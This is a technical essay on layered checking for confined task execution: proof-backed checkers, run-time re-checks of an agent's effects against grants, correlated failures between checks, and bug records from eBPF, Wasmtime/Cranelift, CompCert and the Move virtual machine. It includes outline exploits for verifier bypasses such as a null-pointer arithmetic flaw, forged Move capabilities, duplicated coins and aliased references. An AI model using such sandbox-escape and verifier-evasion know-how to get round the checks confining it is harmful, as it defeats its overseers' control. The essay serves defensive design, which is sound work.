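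The monitor uses the same machine as the proof, so if the machine's start state wrongly permits writes, both accept a write that comes before any request for approval. The row check does not help, because the row lists the operation but not the order. The host's grant is the most independent layer for this rule, and it can still stop the write because it does not depend on the compiler's machine and requires consent to the specific patch.

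The grant is mostly an open check, because no compiler can know in advance whether a person will consent. Here it also repeats part of what the compiler proved, by other means. A designer who wants a repeated check to work despite compiler bugs should look for this kind of overlap rather than run the compiler's own machine a second time.

### What other proofs leave to the run

The ETAS theorems are about a core language and don't cover the compiler, which is a separate program written in Rust. L3M narrows this gap because its runtime and proofs are both written in Lean, so its theorems are about checks in the code that runs. Eisenach and colleagues list the assumptions behind each guarantee. They don't claim a theorem about a whole session, but argue informally that the separate checks together provide confinement.

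Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, give a similar list for a gate that accepts or rejects web requests. The gate packs up to eight access rules, the request and the user's role and permissions into a block of 75 bytes. A tool called EverParse generates C code that examines the block, and an automated solver verifies the code for every possible block. Their main theorem is

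```
V(E(π, q, s)) = true   if and only if   D(π, q, s)
```

Here π is the set of rules, *q* the request and *s* the user's session. D is the decision the rules require, E packs the three inputs into the block, and V is the generated code. The "if" direction excludes false denials, and the "only if" direction false acceptances.

Both systems depend on things outside their theorems:

| System | What the proof covers | What it leaves out | What covers the gap |
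|---|---|---|---|
| L3M | A path's text cannot lead out of the agent's folders | Where symbolic links lead | A check at run time |
| L3M | Start-up creates a permission token only if the grant confers it | Whether other code can forge a token | Checks during the build |
| L3M | Undo restores a file's old bytes | Whether Git returns the bytes it stored | A stated assumption |
| The gate | The generated code decides correctly for every block | The C compiler and the hardware | Trust |
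| The gate | The same | The short routine that copies values into the block | Inspection and tests |
| The gate | The same | Whether the login system assigned the right role | Trust |
| The gate | The same | Whether every request reaches the gate | The seL4 operating system |

seL4 has a famous correctness proof of its own, but Iammongkol and colleagues did not deploy the fully verified configuration.

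The gate checks requests at run time, so it shows that engineers can prove a re-check correct, as they can a checker. The proof limits what the rules can express. The gate compares each request with exact addresses fixed at compile time and has no wildcards, so it could not enforce the invoice grant, which covers any file in a folder.

L3M also shows how two checks can depend on one piece of data. Its web tool compares an address with the hosts listed in a token, and the component that sends the request repeats the comparison. The second comparison guards against a tool that omits the first, but not against a token that lists the wrong hosts, because both use the token's list.

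Another design checks a fresh proof just before each effect. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent that arranges a trip on a budget of 2,000 euros must submit a proof with each booking that the budget will still hold, whatever the hotel's system answers. The software around the agent, called the Airlock, determines what must be proved and makes the booking only if the proof is correct. Because the Airlock checks the same call that it performs, nobody has to assume that a compiler preserved an earlier result or that the task stayed the same. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that the model matches the machine. Ciliberto and colleagues say that users must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world. If the booking tool's description left out a fee, a booking with a correct proof could still break the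 budget.

### Properties that no re-check can enforce

A checker can prove some properties that an executor cannot check again. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the run so far. Schneider proved that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets these conditions:

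1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Most of the invoice grant qualifies, because a read outside the folder or a second post is a violation at a definite step, whatever else the task does. A rule requiring the task to eventually post its summary is not a safety property, because a run that has not posted yet may still do so.

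A deadline would turn that rule into a safety property, but the executor still could not enforce it. The executor can detect that 18:00 has passed, but it can't stop the clock or make the task finish. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a mechanism can block from those it can only observe.

Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose a task may read a salary file and post a number to the accounts department, but must not reveal anything about the salaries. The executor sees the task post the number 4,120. This reveals something about the salaries if different salaries would have produced a different number, but the executor cannot determine that from the one run it observes. A checker can reason about runs that never took place because it has the program's code. Schneider excludes compilers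 and theorem provers from the class of monitors for this reason.

When an executor cannot enforce a rule, it can enforce a stricter one instead. Schneider's example is a monitor that forbids sending anything after reading a file. This prevents leaks from files, but it would also stop the invoice task, which has to read before it can post. If a certificate records that a task leaks nothing, the executor must either rely on the checker or accept many false denials.

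Schneider also showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules. A correct re-check can therefore add refusals, including false ones, but it can never permit an effect that another monitor forbids.

### How often both checks miss

The remaining question is how much protection a repeated check adds when the checker is wrong. Consider only tasks that would cause a forbidden effect if nothing stopped them. The checker misses some of these, and the re-check then misses some of what is left:

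```
P(both miss) = P(checker misses) × P(re-check misses, given that the checker missed)
```

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The last factor is easy to confuse with the re-check's ordinary miss rate, and the two can differ greatly.

In an invented example, the checker misses 1 in 1,000 bad tasks, so 100 out of 100,000 get past it. If the re-check misses 1 in 100 bad tasks, whether or not the checker caught them, then one of the 100,000 gets past both.

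Now suppose that 30 of the checker's 100 misses come from a fault it shares with the re-check, so all 30 get through. The re-check misses 1 in 100 of the other 70, or 0.7 on average, which brings the total to 30.7 tasks, or about 3 in 10,000. The re-check now divides the number of harmful tasks by about three instead of a hundred.

In general, if a share *s* of the checker's misses involves a shared fault, and the re-check misses a fraction *r* of the rest, then

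```
P(re-check misses, given that the checker missed) = s + (1 − s) × r
```

With *s* at 30%, making the re-check ten times better on the other cases lowers this from 30.7% to about 30.1%. Halving the share of common faults lowers it to about 16%. Making the two checks different therefore helps far more than making the re-check more accurate in isolation.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem. If engineers ran the re-check alone on all 100,000 bad tasks, it would miss about 1,030 with the shared fault, compared with 1,000 without it. To find the fault, they would have to test the re-check on the tasks that the checker gets wrong, which are rare and hard to find.

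The two checks can share faults for several reasons. They may call the same routine, such as a function that reads grants. They may follow the same mistaken specification, in which case separate code will not help. Or their programmers may both make errors in the same difficult part of the problem.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers have long hoped that programs written separately would not fail together. In N-version programming, several people or teams independently write versions of the same program, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new experiments with it now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce.

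Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the independence assumption with 27 programs. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere.

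The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Each program produced 241 values per input, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed.

If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

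Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. About half of the faults affected two or more programs, and the researchers did not think ambiguity in the specification had caused any of them.

The counts of joint failures also show why a re-check's own miss rate is a poor guide. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Suppose it were the checker, and one of three Irvine programs were the re-check:

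| Re-check | Its own failures in a million inputs | Failures of version 8 that it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 of 323 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 of 323 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 of 323 |

Version 20 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs but would have caught none of version 8's failures, while version 22, the least reliable program in the experiment, would have caught 89% of them.

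### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students criticized the result for years. They argued that the programming process had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own study, with six programs and a more rigorous process, had found few identical faults.

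In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the rival study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether the programs failed together. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and some programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together because of faults in seemingly unrelated parts of the code. They added that their programs had lower failure rates than those in the Los Angeles studies that reported such rates. The rival study's long specification had also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less room to differ.

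A later NASA experiment supported them. Its 20 programs, written at four universities, did not fail independently either. Eckhardt and colleagues report the experiment in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and stress that redundant software helps only to the degree that design faults lead to independent failures.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, criticised the definition of failure. He argued that a system with several versions gives a wrong answer only if the versions make similar errors at the same time, since otherwise they disagree and the system can detect it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has also failed. Even if Joseph was right, his argument does not help a designer of checkers. When an effect is forbidden, the only wrong decision is to accept it, so two checks that are both wrong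 always agree, and comparing them cannot reveal the error.

Redundancy still improved reliability in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. In their reply, they put the average failure rate of a single program at 7 in 10,000 and that of a group of three deciding by majority vote at 4 in 100,000, about a seventeenfold reduction. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group's failure rate would have been about 1 in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the gain in reliability.

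More testing cannot easily justify the independence assumption either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

A checker and a re-check should have less in common than two versions of one program, because they do different work. The checker analyses loops, branches and unknown values, while the re-check compares one concrete request with a list. A mistake about how many times a loop runs has no counterpart in code that simply counts requests. The two could still share mistakes in tasks both must do, such as reading the grant and deciding whether two paths lead to the same file. Writing them separately helps with this, and the engineers of the Move virtual machine, which runs smart contracts, wrote its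 run-time checks separately from its verifier. But path handling is difficult, and two careful programmers may get it wrong in the same way. For the invoice task, it would be safer for the executor to get an opened file's actual location from the operating system than for a second programmer to write another routine for interpreting paths.

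## Bug records: how often checkers and compilers fail

In the invented example above, the checker missed 1 in 1,000 bad tasks. No such figure exists for real checkers, because engineers record the bugs they find but not how many bad tasks people submit. Vulnerability databases, studies of bug fixes and fuzzing (testing a program with huge numbers of generated inputs) show that checkers and compilers fail, and which parts of them fail. Most of the evidence comes from eBPF and WebAssembly, two widely used systems that check a program before it runs and then usually compile it to machine code. A bug in either step can let a program do something the check was meant to prevent.

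### eBPF: a checker inside the Linux kernel

eBPF lets people load small programs into a running Linux kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or monitor the system. A kernel component called the verifier examines each program's bytecode and rejects programs that might access memory improperly or call kernel functions closed to them. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler then turns the bytecode into machine code. The program runs inside the kernel and requests services by calling approved functions known as helpers.

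The verifier corresponds to the checker, and the runtime (the kernel code that supports the running program and carries out its helper calls) to the executor. The match is imperfect because no user writes a grant and much of the verifier's work concerns memory safety. Proving that low-level code never touches the wrong memory is much harder than finding that a task contains one post.

Lim, Han and Pasquier (2023), in *Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing*, counted 56 publicly catalogued eBPF vulnerabilities from 2010 to 2023, most of them in the verifier. Some came from gaps in the specification, such as early versions not checking the alignment of stack pointers, and others from mistakes in checks that the verifier did attempt. As developers added checks, the verifier grew from 7,306 lines of code in March 2019 to 17,904 in April 2023, which made mistakes harder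 to rule out. Most Linux distributions let only privileged users run eBPF programs.

A larger and more recent study found most flaws elsewhere. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected 11,388 records for the years 2016 to 2025 from three sources: fixes to the kernel's code, reports from an automated kernel-testing service called syzbot, and public vulnerability records. Scripts filtered the records, two researchers settled the doubtful cases, and the team merged records that pointed to the same fix. This left 2,766 flaws:

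| Part of eBPF | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | 1,851 | 67% |
| Verifier | 520 | 19% |
| JIT compiler | 222 | 8% |
| Tools outside the kernel | 172 | 6% |

A second breakdown in the same paper adds up to only 2,234 flaws, but its shares are similar, with 71% in the runtime and 17% in the verifier.

The two studies disagree about the verifier largely because they count different things. Lim and colleagues counted published vulnerabilities, while 88% of the flaws in the newer study, by Chen and colleagues, come from code fixes and only 7% from public vulnerability records. Chen and colleagues call them all vulnerabilities, but the total probably includes many that nobody has shown to be exploitable. People are more likely to publish a flaw that an attacker can use, and a verifier flaw can give an attacker control of the whole kernel. The verifier may therefore cause a minority of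 the flaws but many of the serious ones.

### How the eBPF flaws arise

Chen and colleagues also read a sample of 642 flaws closely enough to assign each a cause. Three kinds of runtime flaw made up almost half:

- 135 were errors in coordinating simultaneous activity, such as deadlocks
- 100 were flaws in other parts of the kernel that eBPF programs could now reach
- 80 were errors in tracking when the kernel may free an object.

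Of the 114 verifier flaws in the sample, 30 were errors in analysing the range of a number, 29 were errors about a pointer or a type, and 14 came from a wrong model of what a helper does. These categories do not separate false acceptances from other failures, such as rejecting a valid program, so 114 is an upper limit on false acceptances in the sample.

One verifier flaw, CVE-2022-23222, shows how a small omission can defeat the whole check. A helper that reserves memory returns either a pointer to the memory or null, which is zero. Programs must not do arithmetic on such a pointer before testing it for null. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of pointer types, and when developers added a new type they forgot to add it to the list. An attacker could then write:

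```
r0 = reserve_memory()     pointer or null
r1 = r0 + 1               the verifier should refuse this line
if r0 is null:
    the verifier concludes that r1 is 0, but r1 is really 1
```

The attacker can multiply `r1` by any number and the verifier will still compute zero. When the program adds the product to a valid pointer, the verifier treats the pointer as unchanged, but at run time the pointer moves by an amount the attacker chooses. This lets the attacker read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

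The JIT compiler can also break a program that the verifier correctly accepted. On LoongArch processors, the compiler added an instruction after every function call to copy the return value between registers. The copy was necessary after calls to helpers, but after calls within the program it overwrote a correct value with a wrong one. In one of the verifier's own tests, this made the program load data from the wrong address, which crashed the kernel. Checking the bytecode more carefully would not have caught the bug, because the compiler added the faulty instruction after the check.

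### WebAssembly and its compilers

The purity gate described earlier uses WebAssembly, a bytecode format that languages such as Rust and C can be compiled to. It runs in web browsers, on servers and on small devices. Each program has its own block of memory and reaches the outside world only through its imports. The software that runs the program, called a runtime, validates the bytecode and then usually compiles it to machine code. If the compiler gets a memory address wrong, valid bytecode can become machine code that reads or writes outside the program's block.

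Compilers have long been a large source of bugs in these runtimes. *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) classifies 311 bugs that users of three runtimes had reported by May 2022, and traces 119 of them (38%) to the stage that generates machine code. Many of the 119 had nothing to do with security. In about a sixth, for example, the compiler failed to produce any machine code.

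Cranelift is the default compiler of Wasmtime, one of the three runtimes. *CLIR* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests it directly, using a tool that takes fragments of real Rust and WebAssembly programs, assembles them into new programs in Cranelift's internal language, and compiles the results for four kinds of processor. Since a program should behave the same on all four, any difference suggests a bug. The tool makes later instructions depend on earlier ones and returns or stores the results, so that the compiler doesn't delete the test code as useless.

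In 72 hours the tool found 24 bugs. Sixteen were crashes in the compiler or a related tool, and eight were miscompilations, in which the compiler produced wrong machine code. Cranelift's developers had confirmed 21 of the bugs and fixed nine when the paper appeared. The three unconfirmed bugs were all miscompilations.

One Cranelift miscompilation affected RISC-V processors. A function computed two results, called another function, and then returned the results. Cranelift failed to preserve the registers that held the results during the call, so the called function could overwrite them. In the invoice task, a bug of this kind could change the total, the host or a file name.

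An attacker who can submit only WebAssembly probably could not reach all 24 bugs. Cao and colleagues note that translation from a higher-level language filters out many unusual patterns before they reach Cranelift. In their comparison, two tools that generate WebAssembly programs together found four bugs, and a tool that generates Rust programs found none. Cranelift's own fuzzer, which also works in the internal language, found three.

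### When a miscompilation breaks the sandbox

A few Cranelift miscompilations could let a program escape its sandbox. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites two on the common x86 processors, from 2021 and 2023. In the 2023 case, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023), Cranelift computed 35-bit addresses where WebAssembly allows only 33 bits. A program could therefore reach up to 32 gigabytes from the start of its memory, although Wasmtime's default settings protected only the first 6 gigabytes.

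A third case followed in April 2026, on the aarch64 processors found in phones and many servers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) explains that the machine code could compute an address differently for the bounds check and for the load, so a program could pass the check with one address and then read from another. `perform` avoids this mistake by carrying out the same `request` object that it has checked. In this case, the run-time check failed because the same faulty compiler had generated both the check and the load.

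The 2026 flaw affected few default installations. According to the advisory text in Julia's *Wasmtime*, on the Julia programming language's security site, it affects only programs with 64-bit memories on aarch64, and only if the host has turned off Wasmtime's default protection against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. The same release fixed a second critical flaw, this one in Winch, an optional compiler for Wasmtime. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) reports a working demonstration of the Winch flaw on aarch64 and only a theoretical risk on x86-64.

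The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, reports in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) that both critical flaws were found using large language models. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (Crichton, 2026) lists 12 advisories fixed on the same day. So many at once suggests that people had begun to search in a new way, rather than that the software had suddenly become worse.

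### Bugs in verified tools

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its verified stages preserve a program's behaviour. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested it and ordinary compilers with random C programs. They found six bugs in CompCert's front end that made it produce wrong code. The proof did not then cover the front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part.

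Two more bugs arose because CompCert's formal model of the processor left out a limit that the real machine has. When a function needed a very large amount of stack space, CompCert emitted an instruction with a number too big for its 16-bit field, which the model allowed. The assembler, a separate program that turns instructions into bytes, rejected the code before it could run.

The proof still made a large difference. The researchers found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but found none in CompCert's. After about six years of processor time, they had found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's latest development version.

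CertiBlock is closer to a checker that issues certificates. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, built it to simplify programs in Scratch, a language in which children build programs from graphical blocks. An untrusted optimiser proposes a change, and a checker accepts it only if it independently establishes that the player would notice no difference. Si and Zhang proved the central rules sound in the Lean proof language. The checker that runs is a separate 9,921-line Python program, which they tested against the model but did not verify.

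An audit before publication found eight false acceptances, although every family of changes had passed its own tests. Six were in two families that had no machine-checked soundness theorem. The other two were in a family that had such a theorem. This family removes a change to a character's appearance if another change replaces it before the screen redraws. The checker did not account for sound blocks that pause the script, which gives the screen time to redraw, or for changes that depend on the previous value.

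Four of the six came from one oversight. The checker let the optimiser delete an unused costume, which didn't change the picture on screen but renumbered the later costumes. If another character displayed the current costume's number, the player saw a different number. The proof was sound for the abstract model, but the Python checker did not account for everything a player could observe.

Si and Zhang fixed all eight errors and added a test for each. They then altered genuine proposals in 4,278 ways, and the checker rejected every one. These alterations mainly tested whether the checker detects an undeclared extra edit, while the eight errors concerned the effects of declared edits. A separate experiment is better evidence for the repaired checker. A simple optimiser without the checker's rules proposed 79 deletions in 300 real projects. Running the programs showed that 18 of the deletions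 changed their behaviour, and the checker rejected all 18.

### Why bug counts give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of the tasks that a checker examined, and bug records rarely include one. Even with a count, the rate can be misleading. Cao and colleagues' tool generated about 1.3 million test programs, and 23% of them led to inconsistent behaviour. We can infer almost nothing about ordinary programs from that figure, because the tool builds unusual programs to provoke failures and one bug can affect thousands of them.

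Testing can also miss most flaws. Chen and colleagues list 514 eBPF flaws for version 5.10 of the Linux kernel. They ran Syzkaller, the fuzzer behind syzbot, on that version for 72 hours. After about 140 million test programs, it had produced three reproducible crashes, all with one cause in the runtime. It found nothing in the verifier or the JIT compiler, although it executed about half the code in the main file of each.

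Part of the reason is that few test programs passed the verifier. Syzkaller kept 4,165 inputs because they reached new code, but only 368 of these contained a program that passed. A fuzzer that looks for crashes may also miss a wrongly accepted program, because such a program can run without crashing. Few recorded bugs may therefore mean that a checker is good or that it was tested in the wrong way.

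### Which of these bugs a re-check would catch

None of these studies asked whether a second check of each effect would have stopped the fault. The descriptions of individual bugs allow a rough answer. Suppose that an executor compares every outside request with a grant, as `perform` does:

| Recorded fault | What happens in the run | Would the re-check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cranelift crashes during compilation | The task never starts | There is nothing to stop |
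| Cranelift corrupts a value on RISC-V | The task may request the wrong effect or send wrong data | Only if the request falls outside the grant |
| The eBPF verifier accepts arithmetic on a pointer that may be null | The program reads and writes kernel memory directly | No |
| Cranelift computes a wrong address | The program accesses memory outside its sandbox | No |
| The eBPF runtime deadlocks or crashes during a permitted operation | The executor mishandles a request that it should accept | No |
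| CertiBlock accepts a change that renumbers costumes | The program displays a wrong number | Only if the grant limits what it may display |

The re-check is most clearly useful when a corrupted value turns a permitted request into a forbidden one, such as a post to another host. Cao and colleagues demonstrated miscompilations that caused wrong outputs, but they did not demonstrate any forbidden effects, so their results show only that such a corruption is possible.

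A repeated check helps only when an earlier stage has gone wrong, so the eBPF sample puts an upper limit on the share of flaws it could catch. Of the 642 flaws in the sample, 179 (28%) are verifier flaws, JIT compiler flaws or mismatches between stages. The re-check would catch fewer than that, because some of these flaws corrupt memory and others only reject valid programs or crash the compiler. Most of the remaining 72% are in the runtime. In a typical example, a deadlock flaw from 2023 (CVE-2023-0160), the program performs a permitted operation and the kernel locks up because its own code takes locks unsafely.

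Memory corruption is the most serious problem for a re-check inside the executor, because a program that can write to the executor's memory can change the stored grant or reset the counter for posts. Chen and colleagues say that run-time checks cannot reliably mitigate the null-pointer flaw. This is right for checks on effects, but Lim and colleagues blocked exploits of two other eBPF flaws by confining every memory access to a sandbox.

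These bug records are better evidence that first layers fail than that re-checking effects would repair the failures. None of the bugs described here is a clear example of a checker accepting a forbidden effect that the program then requested in the ordinary way. This is partly because WebAssembly validation does not compare effects with a user's grant, and the eBPF verifier deals with raw pointers, which a task like `total_invoices` does not have.

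The bug records also affect where to put the re-check. An interpreter for a language without pointers gives a task no direct way to corrupt memory, although the interpreter itself may have bugs. If the executor compiles tasks to machine code, it is safer to keep the grant, the counters and the comparison in a separate process. A task that escaped its sandbox could then send that process any request, but could not rewrite the grant. The operating system would still have to stop the task from opening files or network connections directly.

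## Systems that check twice: the Move virtual machine and Linux kernel extensions

The bug records contain no clear case of a second check stopping a forbidden program that a checker had accepted, but the engineers of Aptos, a blockchain, report several. Aptos runs smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital assets) written in a language called Move. A verifier checks each program's bytecode before it runs, and the Move virtual machine checks many of the same rules again while executing it. In *Defense-in-Depth Runtime Safety in Move*, Gao, Grieskamp and colleagues (2026) describe these run-time checks, the bugs that motivated them and the overhead they add. They are assessing their own system, as all of them work for Aptos Labs and may own part of the company.

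### Why Aptos does not rely on its verifier alone

The Move compiler rejects source code that breaks the language's rules, but attackers can bypass it because Aptos lets anyone submit bytecode, including bytecode written by hand. The verifier is therefore the only check that every program must pass before it runs, and Gao and colleagues call this a single point of failure. Aptos handles billions of dollars in assets and cannot reverse a transaction, so one exploitable bug in the verifier could let an attacker permanently steal or forge assets.

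The verifier is also hard to keep correct because Move keeps growing. Since Aptos launched, the language has gained enums (values that can take one of several forms), closures (function values that carry data with them) and public structs (record types that other modules can use directly). These all interact with the verifier's existing rules. Aptos Foundation's *Proposal to enable bytecode format v10* (2026) records a vote in May 2026 to enable a format that supports public structs and enums.

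The run-time checks share no code with the verifier. They are repeated checks in the sense used earlier, since a program that a correct verifier accepts should always pass them. When a check fails, the machine aborts the transaction and none of its changes take effect. The invoice task lacks this protection, because aborting it does not remove a summary it has already posted.

### Types: a forged key in a list

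Move distinguishes types by name, even if their contents are identical. Programs rely on this when they use values to represent permissions. Suppose an administrative module defines a type called `Capability` and performs a privileged action for any program that presents a value of that type. Only the module that defines a type can create values of it, so an attacker's module cannot create a `Capability`. It can define a type `Fake` with the same contents, but a `Fake` value will not authorize the action as long as the virtual machine keeps the two types apart.

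The verifier once failed to do so. When Move's original developers at Meta added instructions for lists, the verifier did not check that an element matched the type of the list it was joining. In outline, an attack would go like this:

```
keys = empty list of Capability
add Fake(victim) to keys            the verifier should refuse this line
admin_action(first item of keys)    runs with a forged key
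```

The compiler did make this check, so no source program could trigger the bug, but hand-written bytecode could. Aptos learned of the bug before it reached production, through its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws.

The run-time check uses a second stack. Move's instructions pass values to one another on a stack, adding values to the top and taking them off again. The machine keeps a shadow stack that holds the type of each value. Whenever an instruction takes a value, the machine takes the corresponding type from the shadow stack and compares it with the type that the instruction expects:

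| Instruction | Value stack | Shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| Push the list | `keys` | list of `Capability` |
| Push the forged value | `keys`, forged value | list of `Capability`, `Fake` |
| Add the value to the list | Execution stops | Expected `Capability`, found `Fake` |

### Abilities: copying what should be unique

A Move type can have up to four abilities, which let programs copy its values (`copy`), discard them (`drop`), keep them inside stored data (`store`) or use them as stored records in their own right (`key`). A coin type lacks `copy`, so programs cannot duplicate coins.

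When Move gained closures, a corner case broke this rule:

```
f = a closure that programs may copy
h = a closure that holds a coin, so programs may not copy it
write h into f through a reference      the verifier should refuse this line
g = copy of f
f(); g()                                both now use the same coin
```

The bug came from a rule that is safe for values but not for references. Move lets a program treat a value as if it had fewer abilities than it has, since the program only loses options by doing so. But `f` should hold only copyable closures. If a program can treat a reference to `f` as a reference to a variable for closures without `copy`, it can write `h` to `f`. The declared type of `f` still permits copying, so the next line duplicates the coin. Auditors found this bug before the feature went into production.

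Gao and colleagues designed the run-time ability checks to stop such duplication. The virtual machine checks the relevant ability each time it executes an instruction that copies, discards or stores a value, regardless of the verifier's earlier result for that instruction.

For `drop`, the machine tracks which values remain unused when a function ends. This run-time check is more precise than the verifier because it examines only the path that the program took. The verifier has to reject a function if any path through it, even one that can never occur, might leave behind a value that programs may not discard.

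### References: two routes to the same place

A reference lets a program use a value without copying or moving it, and a mutable reference also lets the program change the value. The verifier has to ensure that mutable references in use never overlap and that no reference outlives its value. Overlap is especially dangerous with enums. Suppose that `p` and `q` both lead to the same enum, which can hold either an A or a B:

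```
c = reference to the A inside p
replace the contents of q with a B      q is the same place as p
use c as an A                           c now leads to a B
```

The verifier allowed this because of a bug. It gave each borrowed field a label and assumed that different labels meant different places. For enum fields, carefully written bytecode could attach two labels to one place, though compiled programs never did this. A researcher reported the bug through the bounty programme, and nobody exploited it on the blockchain.

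The run-time reference checker instead builds a tree for each variable, with the whole value at the root and its fields as branches, and records which node each reference points to. It identifies a field by its position in the value, so two references to the same field always point to the same node, whatever labels the bytecode uses. Having a different programmer write the checker would not by itself have ensured this, because that programmer could also have relied on the labels.

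A checker that refused every overlap would reject ordinary programs. Suppose a record `s` has two fields, `a` and `b`, and a program takes a mutable reference to each. To reach `s.b`, the bytecode first creates a temporary reference to the whole of `s`, which overlaps the existing reference to `s.a`, and then narrows it to the field. The checker therefore waits until an overlap does harm:

1. When the program writes through a mutable reference, or moves a value elsewhere, the checker marks every other reference that this invalidates. Gao and colleagues call this poisoning.
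2. The program may still move or discard a marked reference.
3. If the program reads or writes through a marked reference, derives another reference from it or passes it to a function, the machine aborts the transaction.

In the ordinary program, the temporary reference is gone before anything writes through it, so the checker marks nothing. In the attack, replacing the contents of `q` marks `c`, and the machine stops when the program tries to use `c`.

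The run-time checker treats passing a mutable reference to a function as a write, because the function may change anything it can reach through the reference. When a function returns a reference, the checker can identify which argument it came from, whereas the verifier must treat it as if it could have come from any of them. The run-time rules are therefore more permissive. To confirm this, Gao and colleagues showed that the run-time checker accepted bytecode that the verifier rejects but that runs without breaking reference safety.

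### What the exploits show

Bounty reports and internal audits produced several proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of an attack) that got past the verifier but were stopped by the run-time checks. This is direct evidence for repeating a check, because a correct verifier would have rejected all of them. But Gao and colleagues do not say how many of these exploits there were, or how many others got past both layers, so readers cannot calculate how often the run-time checks miss an attack that the verifier has missed.

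Outside researchers have also tested the two layers. *The Billion Dollar Bug*, by the security firm Zellic, describes a flaw the firm found in 2023 while auditing Sui, another blockchain that uses Move. The flaw was in code that all the Move blockchains shared, including Aptos. Before examining a function, the verifier maps the order in which its instructions can run. In a function with 65,534 instructions, the map left out a jump at the end. An attacker could put malicious code where the jump led, and the checks on local variables and references, which both relied on the map, would not analyse it.

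The run-time type and ability checks, which were optional at the time, stopped most simple exploits of this flaw. According to Zellic, they seemed to detect every attempt to discard a value that programs may not discard. They don't need a map of the function, since they follow the instructions as they run. One of Zellic's exploits still got past them:

1. Put a balance of 100 in a list, and take a mutable reference to the balance.
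2. Unpack the list, which moves the balance out of it.
3. Pay a debt with the balance.
4. Use the old reference to take the 100 back.

The type and ability checks could not catch this exploit because every value in it has the right type and the program copies nothing it shouldn't. An older check prevents programs from moving a variable while a reference to it exists, but the exploit avoided this check by putting the balance in a list. The newer reference checker should stop the exploit at step 4, because moving the list invalidates the reference. In June 2026, however, Aptos had not yet put the reference checker into production, so the verifier was still the main defence against attacks like this one.

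It is also unclear how the run-time checks would have handled a more recent bug. Protos' *DeFi platform Summer Finance loses $6M in vault exploit* reports that the security firm Hexens disclosed a flaw in Aptos in July 2026 and estimated that it had put up to $70 billion at risk. The article repeats a description of the flaw as an arbitrary write to the blockchain's state but does not discuss the run-time checks.

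### False denials and hidden bugs

A second layer that refuses valid transactions would be a serious problem for a financial system. Gao and colleagues tested and fuzzed the reference checker, used it to re-execute billions of past Aptos transactions, and observed no false denials. This is strong evidence against false denials for the kinds of program people already run on Aptos. But many transactions probably call the same popular contracts, so the test covered far fewer than a billion different programs. It is also little evidence about missed attacks, since very few past transactions were attacks.

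A working second layer can make engineers less likely to notice that the first is broken. Aptos has tried to counter this by paying for bugs in either layer. In HackenProof's *Aptos Function Values*, a bounty contest for the closure feature, researchers could earn up to $50,000 for getting past the verifier's reference rules, even if the run-time checks stopped the attack. They could earn a separate reward of up to $50,000 for defeating the run-time checks, and up to $1 million for an attack that caused a loss of funds.

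The run-time checks also help test the verifier. When they are on, a wrongly accepted program that would otherwise run without crashing produces an error that a fuzzer can detect.

### What the checks cost

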